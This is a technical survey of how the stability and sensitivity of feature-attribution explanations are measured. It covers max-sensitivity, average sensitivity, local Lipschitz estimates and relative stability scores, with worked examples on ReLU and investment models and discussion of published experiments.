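# Metrics for the Stability and Sensitivity of Attribution Explanations

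## What a stability score for an attribution map measures

An attribution map gives each input feature a score for its importance to a single prediction of a machine-learning model. For a model that assesses loans, the features might be income, debt and age. For an image classifier, they are usually pixels, and the scores form a heatmap, often called a saliency map. People use attribution maps to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence. A stability score measures how much the map changes when the input changes slightly. Many papers refer to stability as robustness.

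*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two features. A model predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The person puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, so the prediction is 115,000. One possible map, (1.05, 10), lists the local slopes, which are the returns on an extra dollar in each investment. Another, (105,000, 10,000), lists what each investment contributes to the total relative to a baseline of zero investment. Both maps are correct, but they rank the features in opposite order.

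*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the six methods that often appear in stability research and gives their formulas.

- The simple gradient is the partial derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, often in absolute value.
- Integrated Gradients averages that derivative along a straight line from a baseline input $x_0$ to the actual input, then multiplies by the distance the feature has travelled. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x_0)$.
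- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradient maps.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, splitting each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it so that the total stays the same.
- LIME hides random parts of the input, records how the output responds, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients are the scores.
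- SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory: a feature's score is the average change in output when it joins the features already present, over all possible orders of joining. Software usually estimates this average from samples.

These methods can disagree sharply even on a function with one feature. Sarpong and Commey take $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 increases the output by about 0.993, and Integrated Gradients assigns the feature exactly that amount. The curve is almost flat at $x = 1$, so the simple gradient there is only 0.034.

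Attribution maps can disagree within a single method as well as between methods. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) changed photographs too slightly for a person to see. The network kept its predicted label, but the saliency maps changed drastically. In one case the highlighted region moved from a truck to the cloud above it. Even random noise changed the maps. Across 512 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, an average of less than 30% of the 1,000 top-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 at one noise level.

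Pairs of pictures like these are persuasive but hard to compare across methods. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argued in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* that visual inspection is subjective, and infeasible for inputs with many dimensions, so they wanted a numerical measure instead.

### The four choices behind the number

Most stability scores fit one template. Write $\phi(x)$ for the attribution map at input $x$. Then

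$$\text{score}(x) \;=\; \underset{x' \in N(x)}{\text{summary}}\;\; \frac{D\big(s(\phi(x)),\, s(\phi(x'))\big)}{c(x, x')}$$

and whoever designs the score has to choose:

1. The perturbed inputs $N(x)$. The limits on them make up the perturbation budget: how far $x'$ may lie from $x$ and in which norm, how many samples or search steps to spend, and whether the prediction must stay the same.
2. The scaling $s$. The maps can stay as they are, or the designer can take absolute values, divide each map by its sum or its length, or replace scores with ranks.
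3. The comparison $D$ between the two maps. This can be an ordinary distance, a rank correlation, the overlap between the top features, or an index of similarity between images.
4. The summary over all the perturbed inputs, usually a maximum or a mean. The divisor $c$ belongs to this step. It is 1 if only the change in the map matters, and $\|x' - x\|$ if the score is a ratio of change in the map to change in the input, as in the local Lipschitz estimate.

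Where $D$ measures similarity and not distance, high values mean stable maps and the worst case is a minimum.

In the investment model, the stability score depends heavily on these choices. Let $N(x)$ contain just two perturbed inputs, one with an extra 1,000 dollars in the first investment and one with an extra 1,000 in the second. The gradient map is (1.05, 10) everywhere, so it does not change under any version of the template. The contribution map moves to (106,050, 10,000) in one case and (105,000, 20,000) in the other, Euclidean distances of 1,050 and 10,000 from the original map. The maximum is 10,000 and the mean is 5,525. Dividing by the size of the perturbation turns the maximum into 10. Scaling every map to length one before comparing them, instead of dividing, gives a maximum of about 0.09. Comparing only the order of the features gives no change, because the first investment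 ranks highest in both cases.

*FRInGe* (2026), a paper on a variant of Integrated Gradients, gives a complete example of a stability score. The procedure adds uniform noise of at most 0.02 to every entry of the input, in ten separate draws. For each draw, it scales each map to length one, takes the Euclidean distance to the original map, and divides by the size of the noise. The score is the largest of the ten results. The paper calls this score Max Sensitivity, although max-sensitivity as Sarpong and Commey define it involves no division. Ten random draws will also tend to miss the worst perturbation, so the paper describes its figure as an approximation, not a bound.

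Other current work fills in the template differently. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares ranks of absolute scores for tabular data and uses structural similarity for images. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) measures average drift under small, non-adversarial noise, using either Euclidean or cosine distance. Scores from papers like these are not on a common scale, and readers need to know all four choices to interpret a given value.

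A stability score depends on the model as much as on the attribution method. When a perturbation $\delta$ moves the input, the simple gradient map changes by approximately $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the model's second derivatives. The map never changes for a linear model, where $H = 0$, but it changes a lot for a network whose output surface bends sharply. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore declined to call the methods broken, since the gradient is the correct slope at both the original and the altered image, and the two slopes differ.

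The stability of an attribution map depends on the model as well as the attribution method. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, added random noise to images and compared the gradient maps before and after, both for ordinary classifiers and for classifiers trained to resist small adversarial changes. With the same attribution method throughout, the maps of the resistant classifiers were about 36 times as similar, by rank correlation, as those of the ordinary ones. For methods that work by removing features, such as LIME and SHAP, *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) proves that the change in the map is at most a constant times the change in the input. One factor in that constant contains the steepest rate at which the model's output can change, and another depends on how the method summarises the effects of removal.

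### Other things called sensitivity

In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) reviewed the formulas that researchers use to describe explanations and found that some terms refer to several quantities and some quantities have several names. The use of "sensitivity" is especially inconsistent. In stability scores, it means how much the map changes when the input changes, and lower is usually better.

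When the model's weights change, the preference reverses, and the map should change too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random values and checked whether the maps changed. For $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new map, and a map that stayed the same could not show what the model has learned. The simple gradient passed this test. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the test depends on the data, and that Guided Backpropagation also passes on tasks built to control for this. Still, the test exposes a gap in any score based only on input changes, because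 a method that ignored the model altogether, such as an edge detector, might score very well.

An attribution map can also be sensitive to the settings of the method that produced it. Bansal and colleagues held the model and image fixed and varied the random seed in LIME, the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad, and the patch size in an occlusion method that slides a blank square across the image. The maps changed in each case. When the patch size changed by one pixel, the maps stayed nearly identical by structural similarity, but their accuracy at locating the object varied by about 10% of its mean.

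Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, isolate random variation by running each method 50 times on the same input and measuring how far down the ranking the features remain clearly separated. On four tabular datasets with a random forest as the model, the reliable part of SHAP's ranking was at least as long as LIME's for 74% to 100% of inputs, depending on the dataset. Run-to-run variation can distort an input-stability score. If two LIME maps of the same input differ, part of the difference between the maps at $x$ and $x'$ is sampling noise, unless the evaluator fixes the seed or averages over many runs.

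Sensitivity-n, in spite of its name, has nothing to do with stability. It is a test of faithfulness, meaning whether the map matches what the model does. As Ancona and colleagues define it, a method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the scores of those features add up to the drop in output when they are removed:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x) = f(x) - f(x_{[S=0]}).$$

The contribution map for the two investments satisfies this condition exactly. Without the first investment, the predicted capital falls by 105,000, which is its score. The gradient map, with a score of 1.05, is far from satisfying the condition, though it is perfectly stable, because it was not meant to describe contributions. For nonlinear models, none of the methods that Ancona and colleagues analysed satisfies the condition for every $n$, so in practice evaluators draw random sets of features and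 compute the correlation between the two sides. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) uses this correlation to check whether the signs and sizes of the scores predict changes in the output. A higher correlation is better, so a reader who mistakes a column of these values for a stability result will rank the methods in reverse.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, also defines an axiom called Sensitivity(a). If an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and have different predictions, that feature must get a nonzero score. The simple gradient can violate this where the function is flat. The axiom does not involve perturbations or comparisons of maps.

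### Whether a map ought to be stable

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola offer two reasons for wanting stability. First, if an explanation is to be valid around a point, and not only at it, it should stay roughly constant nearby. Second, someone may want to use the explanation to make predictions, as a simple stand-in for the complex model, and a stable explanation can serve that purpose at least within a small neighbourhood. Subhash and colleagues add that users tend to assume that an explanation for one case carries over to cases that look the same, and may act wrongly if it does not.

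Both of the original reasons fit slope-like maps better than contribution maps. A linear stand-in is useful because its slopes hold over a region. Contributions are different, because in methods such as Integrated Gradients they must add up to $f(x) - f(x_0)$. When the output changes, the sum has to change by the same amount, and so

$$\sum_i |\phi_i(x') - \phi_i(x)| \;\ge\; |f(x') - f(x)|.$$

Some movement is therefore compulsory. A contribution map that stayed constant while the prediction moved would simply be wrong about the total.

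Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. They imagine an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, where the noise matters for only some images. They doubt that there is an absolute answer to whether the map should include the noisy pixels. Someone debugging the model wants an exact trace from output back to input, so the map should probably include them. For someone who wants to understand the phenomenon that the model predicts, they argue that the map should include only the evidence the model uses consistently, and that it may need to be even more stable than the model.

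The drawback of the second answer is that a map steadier than the model leaves out some of the model's behaviour. Subhash and colleagues point out that strictly limiting how fast the map may change also suppresses its response to small perturbations that alter the prediction. They prefer to maximise stability while requiring the map to be faithful.

A stability test can be limited to perturbations that leave the prediction nearly unchanged, but this does not settle whether instability comes from the attribution method or from the network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give an example in which perturbing a photograph of a bull mastiff moved the model's probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but changed the saliency map markedly. The network's behaviour around the input may also have changed, even though its output barely did. For example, the function $|x|$ has the same value at 0.01 and −0.01,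 but its slope is 1 at the first point and −1 at the second. Many neural networks are piecewise linear and have many such kinks, so their gradients can also change abruptly between inputs with nearly the same output.

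## Scores based on distance: max-sensitivity, average sensitivity and local Lipschitz constants

An attribution map is a list of numbers, so the simplest way to compare two maps is to take the distance between them. The most common stability scores do this and differ mainly in how they summarise the distances. Max-sensitivity takes the largest distance, average sensitivity takes the mean, and the local Lipschitz estimate divides each distance by the size of the change in the input, then takes the largest ratio.

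Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined max-sensitivity as

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|.$$

A value of 0.5 means that every input within radius $r$ of $x$ has a map within 0.5 of the map at $x$.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, added the average version:

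$$\text{SENS}_{\text{avg}}(x, r) = \int_{N_r(x)} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|\; p(x')\, dx',$$

where $p$ says how likely each neighbour is. In the simplest case every point in the ball is equally likely. Bhatt and colleagues use a narrower neighbourhood for both scores: $N_r(x)$ contains only points from the dataset that lie within $r$ of $x$ and receive the same prediction.

The local Lipschitz estimate comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola:

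$$\hat L(x) = \max_{0<\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|x'-x\|_2}.$$

A function is Lipschitz continuous if some constant $L$ exists such that its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. The usual definition covers the whole input space, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola saw no reason to expect similar explanations for very distant inputs, so they look only within a radius $\epsilon$. (Their formula has "argmax", which would normally mean the input where the maximum occurs. They use it for the maximum itself.)

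They also give a finite-sample form, in which $x'$ ranges only over other examples in a dataset $X$:

$$\tilde L_X(x) = \max_{x' \in X,\; 0<\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|x'-x\|_2}.$$

This suits categorical data, because adding 0.03 to a yes-or-no feature produces an impossible record. It is also trivial to compute. However, it is a weaker test because the dataset points in a ball are a small subset of the ball, so $\tilde L_X$ can never exceed $\hat L$ for the same ball. A point with no other dataset points in its ball gets no score.

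### How the scores bound one another

Yeh and colleagues point out that a bound on the Lipschitz ratio is also a bound on max-sensitivity. Let $L$ be the largest ratio within radius $r$ of $x$. Then for any other point $x'$ in the ball,

$$\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\| = \frac{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}\,\|x'-x\| \;\le\; L\,\|x'-x\| \;\le\; L\,r.$$

This holds for every $x'$, including the one whose map is farthest from the map at $x$, so $\text{SENS}_{\max}(x,r) \le r L$. The two sides are equal when the largest ratio occurs at the edge of the ball, for instance when the map changes at a steady rate as the input moves away from $x$.

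The radius and the denominator have to use the same norm for the bound $\epsilon L$ to hold. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search a box, in which each feature can move by up to $\epsilon$, but divide by Euclidean distance. The corners of a box with $d$ features are $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$ from its centre, so the bound becomes $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon L$. An image from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, which makes the bound 28 times as large.

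However, a small max-sensitivity does not bound the ratio, because the map's whole change may occur over a tiny distance. Subhash and colleagues note that a map with bounded max-sensitivity can still jump abruptly inside the ball, whereas a bounded ratio forces the map at $x'$ to approach the map at $x$ as $x'$ approaches $x$. Continuity does not bound the ratio either, as Sarpong and Commey note in their list of stability axioms. For example, with one feature, the map $\phi(x) = \sqrt{|x|}$ is continuous, but its ratio between 0 and $x$ is $1/\sqrt{|x|}$, which grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0.

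### Kinks in ReLU networks

The difference between a distance and a ratio matters most for gradient maps of ReLU networks. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant inside each linear region and jumps at the borders between regions.

A single unit is enough to show the effect. Take

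$$f(x) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The gradient map is $(0, 0)$ where $x_1 + x_2 < 1$ and $(1, 1)$ where $x_1 + x_2 > 1$. The distance between these maps is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. At the point $(0.5, 0.49)$ the sum is 0.99, which is 0.01 short of the kink, and the nearest point on the kink is $0.01/\sqrt2 \approx 0.007$ away. Just past it, the map has changed by $\sqrt2$ while the input has moved by barely more than 0.007, so the ratio approaches

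$$\frac{\sqrt2}{0.01/\sqrt2} = \frac{2}{0.01} = 200.$$

At $(0.5, 0.499)$ the shortfall is 0.001 and the ratio approaches 2,000. The table gives the scores at these points and at one further away. The scores use a Euclidean radius of 0.1 and, for the mean, neighbours spread evenly over the disc.

| Point | Distance to kink | Max-sensitivity | Average sensitivity | Lipschitz ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
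| (0.5, 0.37) | 0.092 | 1.41 | 0.02 | 15 |
| (0.5, 0.49) | 0.007 | 1.41 | 0.64 | 200 |
| (0.5, 0.499) | 0.0007 | 1.41 | 0.70 | 2,000 |

The ratio is finite at each of these points but unbounded over the region, since a point can lie arbitrarily close to the kink. Max-sensitivity cannot exceed the largest distance between two maps, which is finite for a ReLU network because the gradient takes only finitely many values, one per linear region. One reason Yeh and colleagues give for preferring max-sensitivity is that it stays finite whenever the attribution scores are bounded, which makes it easier to estimate reliably.

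With a smaller radius of $r = 0.005$, no neighbour of $(0.5, 0.49)$ lies on the other side of the kink, so all three scores are 0. As the radius shrinks, the ratio tends to the norm of the map's derivative, if that derivative exists. For a gradient map, the derivative is the Hessian, which in a ReLU network is zero everywhere except at the kinks. A gradient map can therefore score a perfect 0 at almost every input if the radius is small enough, yet still have an arbitrarily large ratio somewhere nearby.

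Replacing the ReLU with a smooth curve makes the ratio finite, but it can still be large. Softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta v})$, is a rounded version of the ReLU that becomes sharper as $\beta$ grows. If $f$ uses softplus, the norm of its Hessian is at most $\beta/2$, and so is the ratio. With $\beta = 1$ the bound is 0.5. With $\beta = 1000$ it is 500, even though the model's output differs from the ReLU version by less than 0.001 everywhere. Two models with nearly identical predictions can therefore have gradient maps with very different Lipschitz constants.

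### Estimating max-sensitivity by sampling

For real models, nobody can check every input in the ball, so researchers estimate the scores. Yeh and colleagues use Monte Carlo sampling, meaning that they try random points:

1. Compute the attribution map at $x$ and scale it to length one.
2. Draw 50 random inputs from the box in which each feature differs from its original value by at most 0.1.
3. Compute and scale the map at each of these inputs.
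4. Take the distance from each map to the original, and keep the largest.

They repeat this for 50 images and report the mean. Average sensitivity needs only one change: keep the mean distance in step 4.

The procedure is simple but can take a lot of computation, because each image requires 51 maps. Each SmoothGrad map in the same experiments averages gradients at 200 noisy inputs, so one max-sensitivity value for SmoothGrad takes about 10,200 gradient computations.

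Unless the attribution method is itself random, a sampled maximum is a lower bound on the true maximum, because the draws can miss the worst input. At $(0.5, 0.37)$ in the ReLU example, only about 1.4% of the disc lies beyond the kink. Fifty random draws would all miss that region about half the time, and the estimate would then be 0 instead of 1.41. Images have many thousands of dimensions, and the inputs that change the map most may occupy a far smaller share of the box. Subhash and colleagues note that random draws do give an unbiased estimate of the mean. A given run may come out too high or too low, but there is no systematic error.

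Bhatt and colleagues use real examples as neighbours. They sample some test points and a larger set of training points, find the training points within $r$ of each test point, and compute the mean and maximum distance between the maps. They average the results over ten random runs. The number of comparisons depends on how dense the data are around each test point, so the evaluator cannot set it directly.

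### Estimating the Lipschitz ratio by searching

Random sampling estimates the maximum ratio poorly, because the largest values often come from inputs that are very close to $x$ and just across a border. At $(0.5, 0.49)$ the true maximum is 200, but 50 uniform draws from the disc of radius 0.1 have only about an 18% chance of finding a ratio of at least 100.

The obvious alternative is to climb towards the maximum by following the gradient of the ratio. This requires an attribution method that is differentiable from end to end, which LIME and SHAP are not. They are also slow, since each new map means fitting a new model to many outputs of the original one. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore used Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are expensive to evaluate and have no usable gradient. In its standard form it works like this:

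1. Compute the ratio at a few starting inputs in the box around $x$.
2. Fit a cheap statistical model that predicts the ratio at untried inputs, with a measure of its own uncertainty.
3. Choose the next input by weighing a high predicted ratio against high uncertainty, so that the search covers both promising and unexplored areas.
4. Compute the true ratio there, update the statistical model, and repeat until the budget runs out.
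5. Report the largest ratio found.

They set $\epsilon = 0.1$ and allowed 200 evaluations for most methods, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP because of the computing time. The result is again a lower bound, and how close it comes to the true maximum depends on the search effort. The common statistical models also assume a fairly smooth function, so a ratio that jumps from 0 to 200 across a kink is hard to model with them.

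### The 2018 experiments

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, which introduced the ratio, used it to test seven attribution methods in several settings. In the paper's opening two-dimensional example, LIME and SHAP gave stable maps for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network their maps varied considerably between neighbouring inputs, and the two methods often disagreed.

The first experiments used random forests on tabular datasets from the public UCI repository. They included only LIME and SHAP, since the other methods in the study need a network's gradients or activations. The researchers sampled test points from each dataset and searched around each one for the worst ratio. In one example from the Boston housing data, two almost identical inputs received considerably different maps.

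The experiment on COMPAS, a dataset about defendants' risk of reoffending, used the finite-sample ratio because the features are categorical. The model was a logistic regression, and the neighbours came from a test set of about 600 people. The worst pair in such a test is easier to interpret than an artificial perturbation because it consists of real records of two similar people who would receive different explanations.

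The MNIST model was a convolutional network. When the researchers added random noise to a digit, the predicted probability barely changed, but the maps varied considerably, and those from LIME and an occlusion method changed dramatically. They then ran the search for the worst ratio on 100 test digits. Small perturbations affected every method significantly, and LIME the most. They attribute LIME's greater sensitivity to its use of superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that receive a single score.

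The search took too much computation to repeat on many full-size photographs, so they ran it on only a few ImageNet images. It produced the earlier bull mastiff example, in which the saliency map changed but the prediction barely did. This shows that such perturbations exist for a large network, but the sample is too small to tell how common they are.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that the methods were mostly not robust, and that methods that only query the model, such as LIME and SHAP, were more prone to instability than gradient-based methods. LIME's run-to-run variation might explain part of the difference, because this variation does not shrink as $x'$ approaches $x$. If it changes the explanation by 0.05 and $x'$ is only 0.001 away from $x$, the ratio is 50 even if the change in input had no effect. The smaller search budget for LIME and SHAP does not explain the difference,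 because fewer evaluations would tend to make them look more stable.

A companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), used the ratio to evaluate a model designed to be stable. The model computes its prediction as a weighted sum, $f(x) = \theta(x)^\top h(x)$, where $h(x)$ contains either the input features or a small set of learned concepts, and the weights $\theta(x)$ serve as the attribution map. A penalty during training keeps the weights close to constant around each input. The ratio for this model divides by the change in $h(x)$ rather than in $x$. By this measure, the model was consistently and substantially more stable than the other methods on the datasets tested. The penalty traded some accuracy for stability, though little on MNIST, where accuracy fell from 99.11% with no penalty to 98.7% with the strongest.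 On some other datasets, a moderate penalty improved accuracy.

### What later work uses

All three scores remain in use, but sampling is much more common than searching. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, estimates max-sensitivity and average sensitivity by adding uniform noise to each type of input separately and recomputing the map. The Lipschitz ratio appears in *There is More to Attention* (2025), a paper on image models, together with the objection that it penalises a correct map whenever the model itself is unstable. *FRInGe* reports a "Max Sensitivity" that is really a sampled ratio. It takes the mean of its other scores across images and the median of this one, which keeps a few extreme images from dominating the result but also hides them.

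Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, computed both max-sensitivity and average sensitivity on 32 datasets, with 20 perturbations per input. They compared LIME, SHAP and Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its mean and records the change in output. For the weakest models, on inputs that every model classified correctly, Feature Ablation was more stable than LIME by average sensitivity (0.067 against 0.134) but much less stable by max-sensitivity (0.697 against 0.132). The same reversal occurred for the strongest models.

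Feature Ablation would produce this kind of disagreement if it were usually steady but occasionally jumped. However, LIME's average of 0.134 is larger than its maximum of 0.132, which is impossible if both scores come from the same draws. The largest of 20 distances also cannot be more than 20 times their mean, yet in one group of inputs Feature Ablation has a mean maximum of 12.798 and a mean average of 0.268, a factor of 48. The two scores must therefore come from different draws or use different scales, although the paper describes the same perturbation process for both. The reversal may well be real, but these figures are weak evidence for its size. Computing both scores from one set of perturbations avoids the problem.

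Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, keep the ratio but drop the worst case. Their score, which they call explainer astuteness, is the probability that two inputs drawn from the data, given that they lie within $r$ of each other, have maps no further apart than $\lambda$ times the distance between the inputs:

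$$A_{r,\lambda} = P\big(\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\| \le \lambda\,\|x-x'\| \;\big|\; \|x-x'\|\le r\big).$$

The score lies between 0 and 1, and higher is more stable. A kink no longer makes the value infinite. In the ReLU example with $\lambda = 20$, a pair fails only if its two points lie on opposite sides of the kink and are less than $\sqrt2/20 \approx 0.07$ apart. Khan and colleagues also prove lower bounds on astuteness that depend on how smooth the model is, and find in experiments that smoother models have more astute explanations. However, the user has to choose $\lambda$, and a pair that barely exceeds the limit lowers the score as much as one that exceeds it a thousandfold.

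### What a maximum, a mean and a ratio hide

A maximum does not show how common the instability is. In the table for the ReLU example, max-sensitivity is 1.41 at all three points, but the share of neighbours with a different map ranges from 1.4% to almost 50%. Subhash and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of scores that take a maximum, because if the map varies smoothly except at a few isolated points, those points determine the score. This is appropriate if the concern is an attacker who can choose the perturbation, but it may be far too pessimistic if the concern is measurement noise.

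A mean has the opposite problem, because it can improve while the worst cases stay about as bad as before. To make SHAP maps more stable, Bhatt and colleagues built a method that explains an input with a weighted average of the maps of its nearest neighbours in the training data. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, this lowered the average sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.13, but the max-sensitivity only from 1.20 to 1.18.

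A ratio does not show the size of the change. Suppose a map jumps by 0.001 across a kink 0.000001 away. The ratio is 1,000, five times the value at $(0.5, 0.49)$, but no user would notice the difference between the two maps. The change at $(0.5, 0.49)$ is obvious, because the map goes from giving both features no importance to giving both full importance.

None of these scores has an ideal value. Zero is the lowest possible, but a constant map that ignores the input achieves it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that a reasonable value depends on the application, and they use their estimates only to compare methods. They also describe the Lipschitz ratio as unitless, which is not true for most attribution methods. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, each entry of a gradient map becomes 255 times smaller and the distances between inputs become 255 times larger, so the ratio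 falls by a factor of about 65,000. For a map of contributions, which is in units of the output, the same change divides the ratio by 255 and leaves max-sensitivity unchanged, provided the radius is rescaled too.

Comparisons between methods also need care. Subhash and colleagues note that maps from different methods can have different ranges, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. Many papers therefore scale each map to length one first. Even after scaling, the scores depend heavily on the setting. Bhatt and colleagues report a max-sensitivity for SHAP on the income dataset Adult of 0.060 in one experiment with a radius of 2 and 0.68 in another with a radius of 1. The ranking of methods also changed with the data. By both the maximum and the mean, Integrated Gradients was the most stable of six methods on Adult but the second least stable on Iris, where the simple gradient was the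 most stable. SHAP was the most stable on a set of hospital records.

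## Scores that allow for change in the model's own behaviour

The Lipschitz ratio can be enormous near a kink in a ReLU network, even though the gradient map is correct on both sides. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that such scores assume a model behaves the same way on any two similar inputs. The scores also ignore available evidence about the model's behaviour, such as its internal activations. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a map meant to represent how the model works should change when the model works differently.

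They illustrate this with a small neural network trained on a two-dimensional dataset of circles. The network assigned every perturbed copy of a test point to the same class as the original. But for some copies, the network's internal activations were far from those of the original and resembled those of the other class.

However, Subhash and colleagues note that a map can also change faster than the model's output, as raw gradients often do. A pure distance score does not distinguish this case from one where the map correctly follows a fast-changing model.

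### Relative stability

Agarwal and colleagues divide the change in the map by a change in the input, in the model's internal representation or in its output. Write the relative change between two vectors as

$$R(a, a') = \left\| \frac{a - a'}{a} \right\|_p,$$

where the division is entry by entry. Let $h(x)$ be the activations of a hidden layer and $z(x)$ the logits, the model's raw class scores before it converts them to probabilities. The three scores are

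$$\text{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{R(\phi(x), \phi(x'))}{\max(R(x, x'),\, \epsilon_{\min})},$$

$$\text{RRS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{R(\phi(x), \phi(x'))}{\max(R(h(x), h(x')),\, \epsilon_{\min})},$$

$$\text{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{R(\phi(x), \phi(x'))}{\max(\|z(x) - z(x')\|_p,\, \epsilon_{\min})}.$$

RIS, RRS and ROS stand for relative input stability, relative representation stability and relative output stability. In all three, $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and higher values mean less stable maps. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. The denominator of ROS is an ordinary distance, not a relative change, despite the name.

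The three scores can give very different verdicts on the same pair of inputs. Suppose a model raises an alarm when two sensors disagree by more than 0.005. It computes

$$f(x) = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1) = |x_1 - x_2|,$$

with one hidden unit for each term. The original readings are (1.01, 1.00) and the perturbed readings are (1.00, 1.01). The output is 0.01 and the alarm sounds in both cases, but a different hidden unit is active. The gradient map goes from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). This is correct, because raising the first reading widens the disagreement in the original case and narrows it in the perturbed one.

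Each entry of the map has changed by 200%, so with the Euclidean norm the numerator is $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.83$. The table uses the values that enter the two hidden units, which go from (0.01, −0.01) to (−0.01, 0.01), and sets $\epsilon_{\min}$ to $10^{-6}$.

| Score | Denominator | Ratio for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| RIS | 0.014 | 201 |
| RRS | 2.83 | 1 |
| ROS | 0, replaced by $10^{-6}$ | 2.8 million |

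The map is very unstable by RIS, but by RRS it changes by exactly the same proportion as the hidden layer. The two scores also disagree for other pairs. As the original readings approach each other, RIS grows without limit, but RRS never exceeds 2 for this model.

Agarwal and colleagues propose ROS for models whose internals are unavailable. An Integrated Gradients map has to change when the output does, and ROS allows for this legitimate change by dividing by the size of the change in the output. But ROS does not answer the objection here, because it gives the worst scores when the model reaches the same output through a different internal computation.

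Agarwal and colleagues also relate the scores through the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the hidden layer. The relation is easiest to see if relative change means the length of the change divided by the length of the original vector. Then

$$\text{RIS}(x) \;\le\; L\,\frac{\|x\|}{\|h(x)\|}\;\text{RRS}(x).$$

(The paper prints the fraction inverted, but its derivation leads to this form.) The map can therefore look unstable relative to the input either because it changes more than the hidden layer does or because the hidden layer magnifies small changes in the input. In the alarm model, $L$ is 2 and the right-hand side for the pair is 201, so the hidden layer's magnification accounts for all of the instability.

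### Small denominators and idle units

The ROS value of 2.8 million depends more on $\epsilon_{\min}$ than on the map. With $\epsilon_{\min} = 0.001$, it would be 2,830. Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, sets $\epsilon_{\min}$ to $10^{-6}$ by default in its version of RIS and returns no score if the perturbation changes the prediction. Taking the maximum over many perturbed inputs makes the problem worse because it selects the pairs with the smallest denominators.

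The constant also does not correct for small entries in the numerator. If a map goes from (10, 0.001) to (10, 0.101), its relative change is 100, although the important feature's score is unchanged and the other feature still hardly matters. If it goes from (10, 0.001) to (5, 0.001), the relative change is only 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues chose percentages so that they could compare methods whose scores have very different ranges, but this means that unimportant features can dominate the result.

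Entries near zero have the opposite effect in the denominator. For example, the alarm model could have a third hidden unit, with no connection to the output, whose value goes from 0.001 to 0.101 between the two inputs. Adding this unit would not change the output or the gradient map, but it would lower the RRS ratio from 1 to 0.03. RRS therefore depends on which layer the evaluator chooses and on whether the activity in that layer matters to the prediction.

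Run-to-run randomness can inflate these ratios, as it does the Lipschitz ratio. The size of this effect depends on the method and the data. For example, Conti and colleagues found SHAP's scores almost identical across runs on two of their four datasets.

### Experiments with relative stability

Agarwal and colleagues tested six attribution methods and a random control on three tabular datasets about credit risk, bail and income. The models were logistic regressions and networks with one hidden layer of 100 units. For each dataset and model they sampled 100 test points, generated 50 perturbed copies of each, and computed all three scores.

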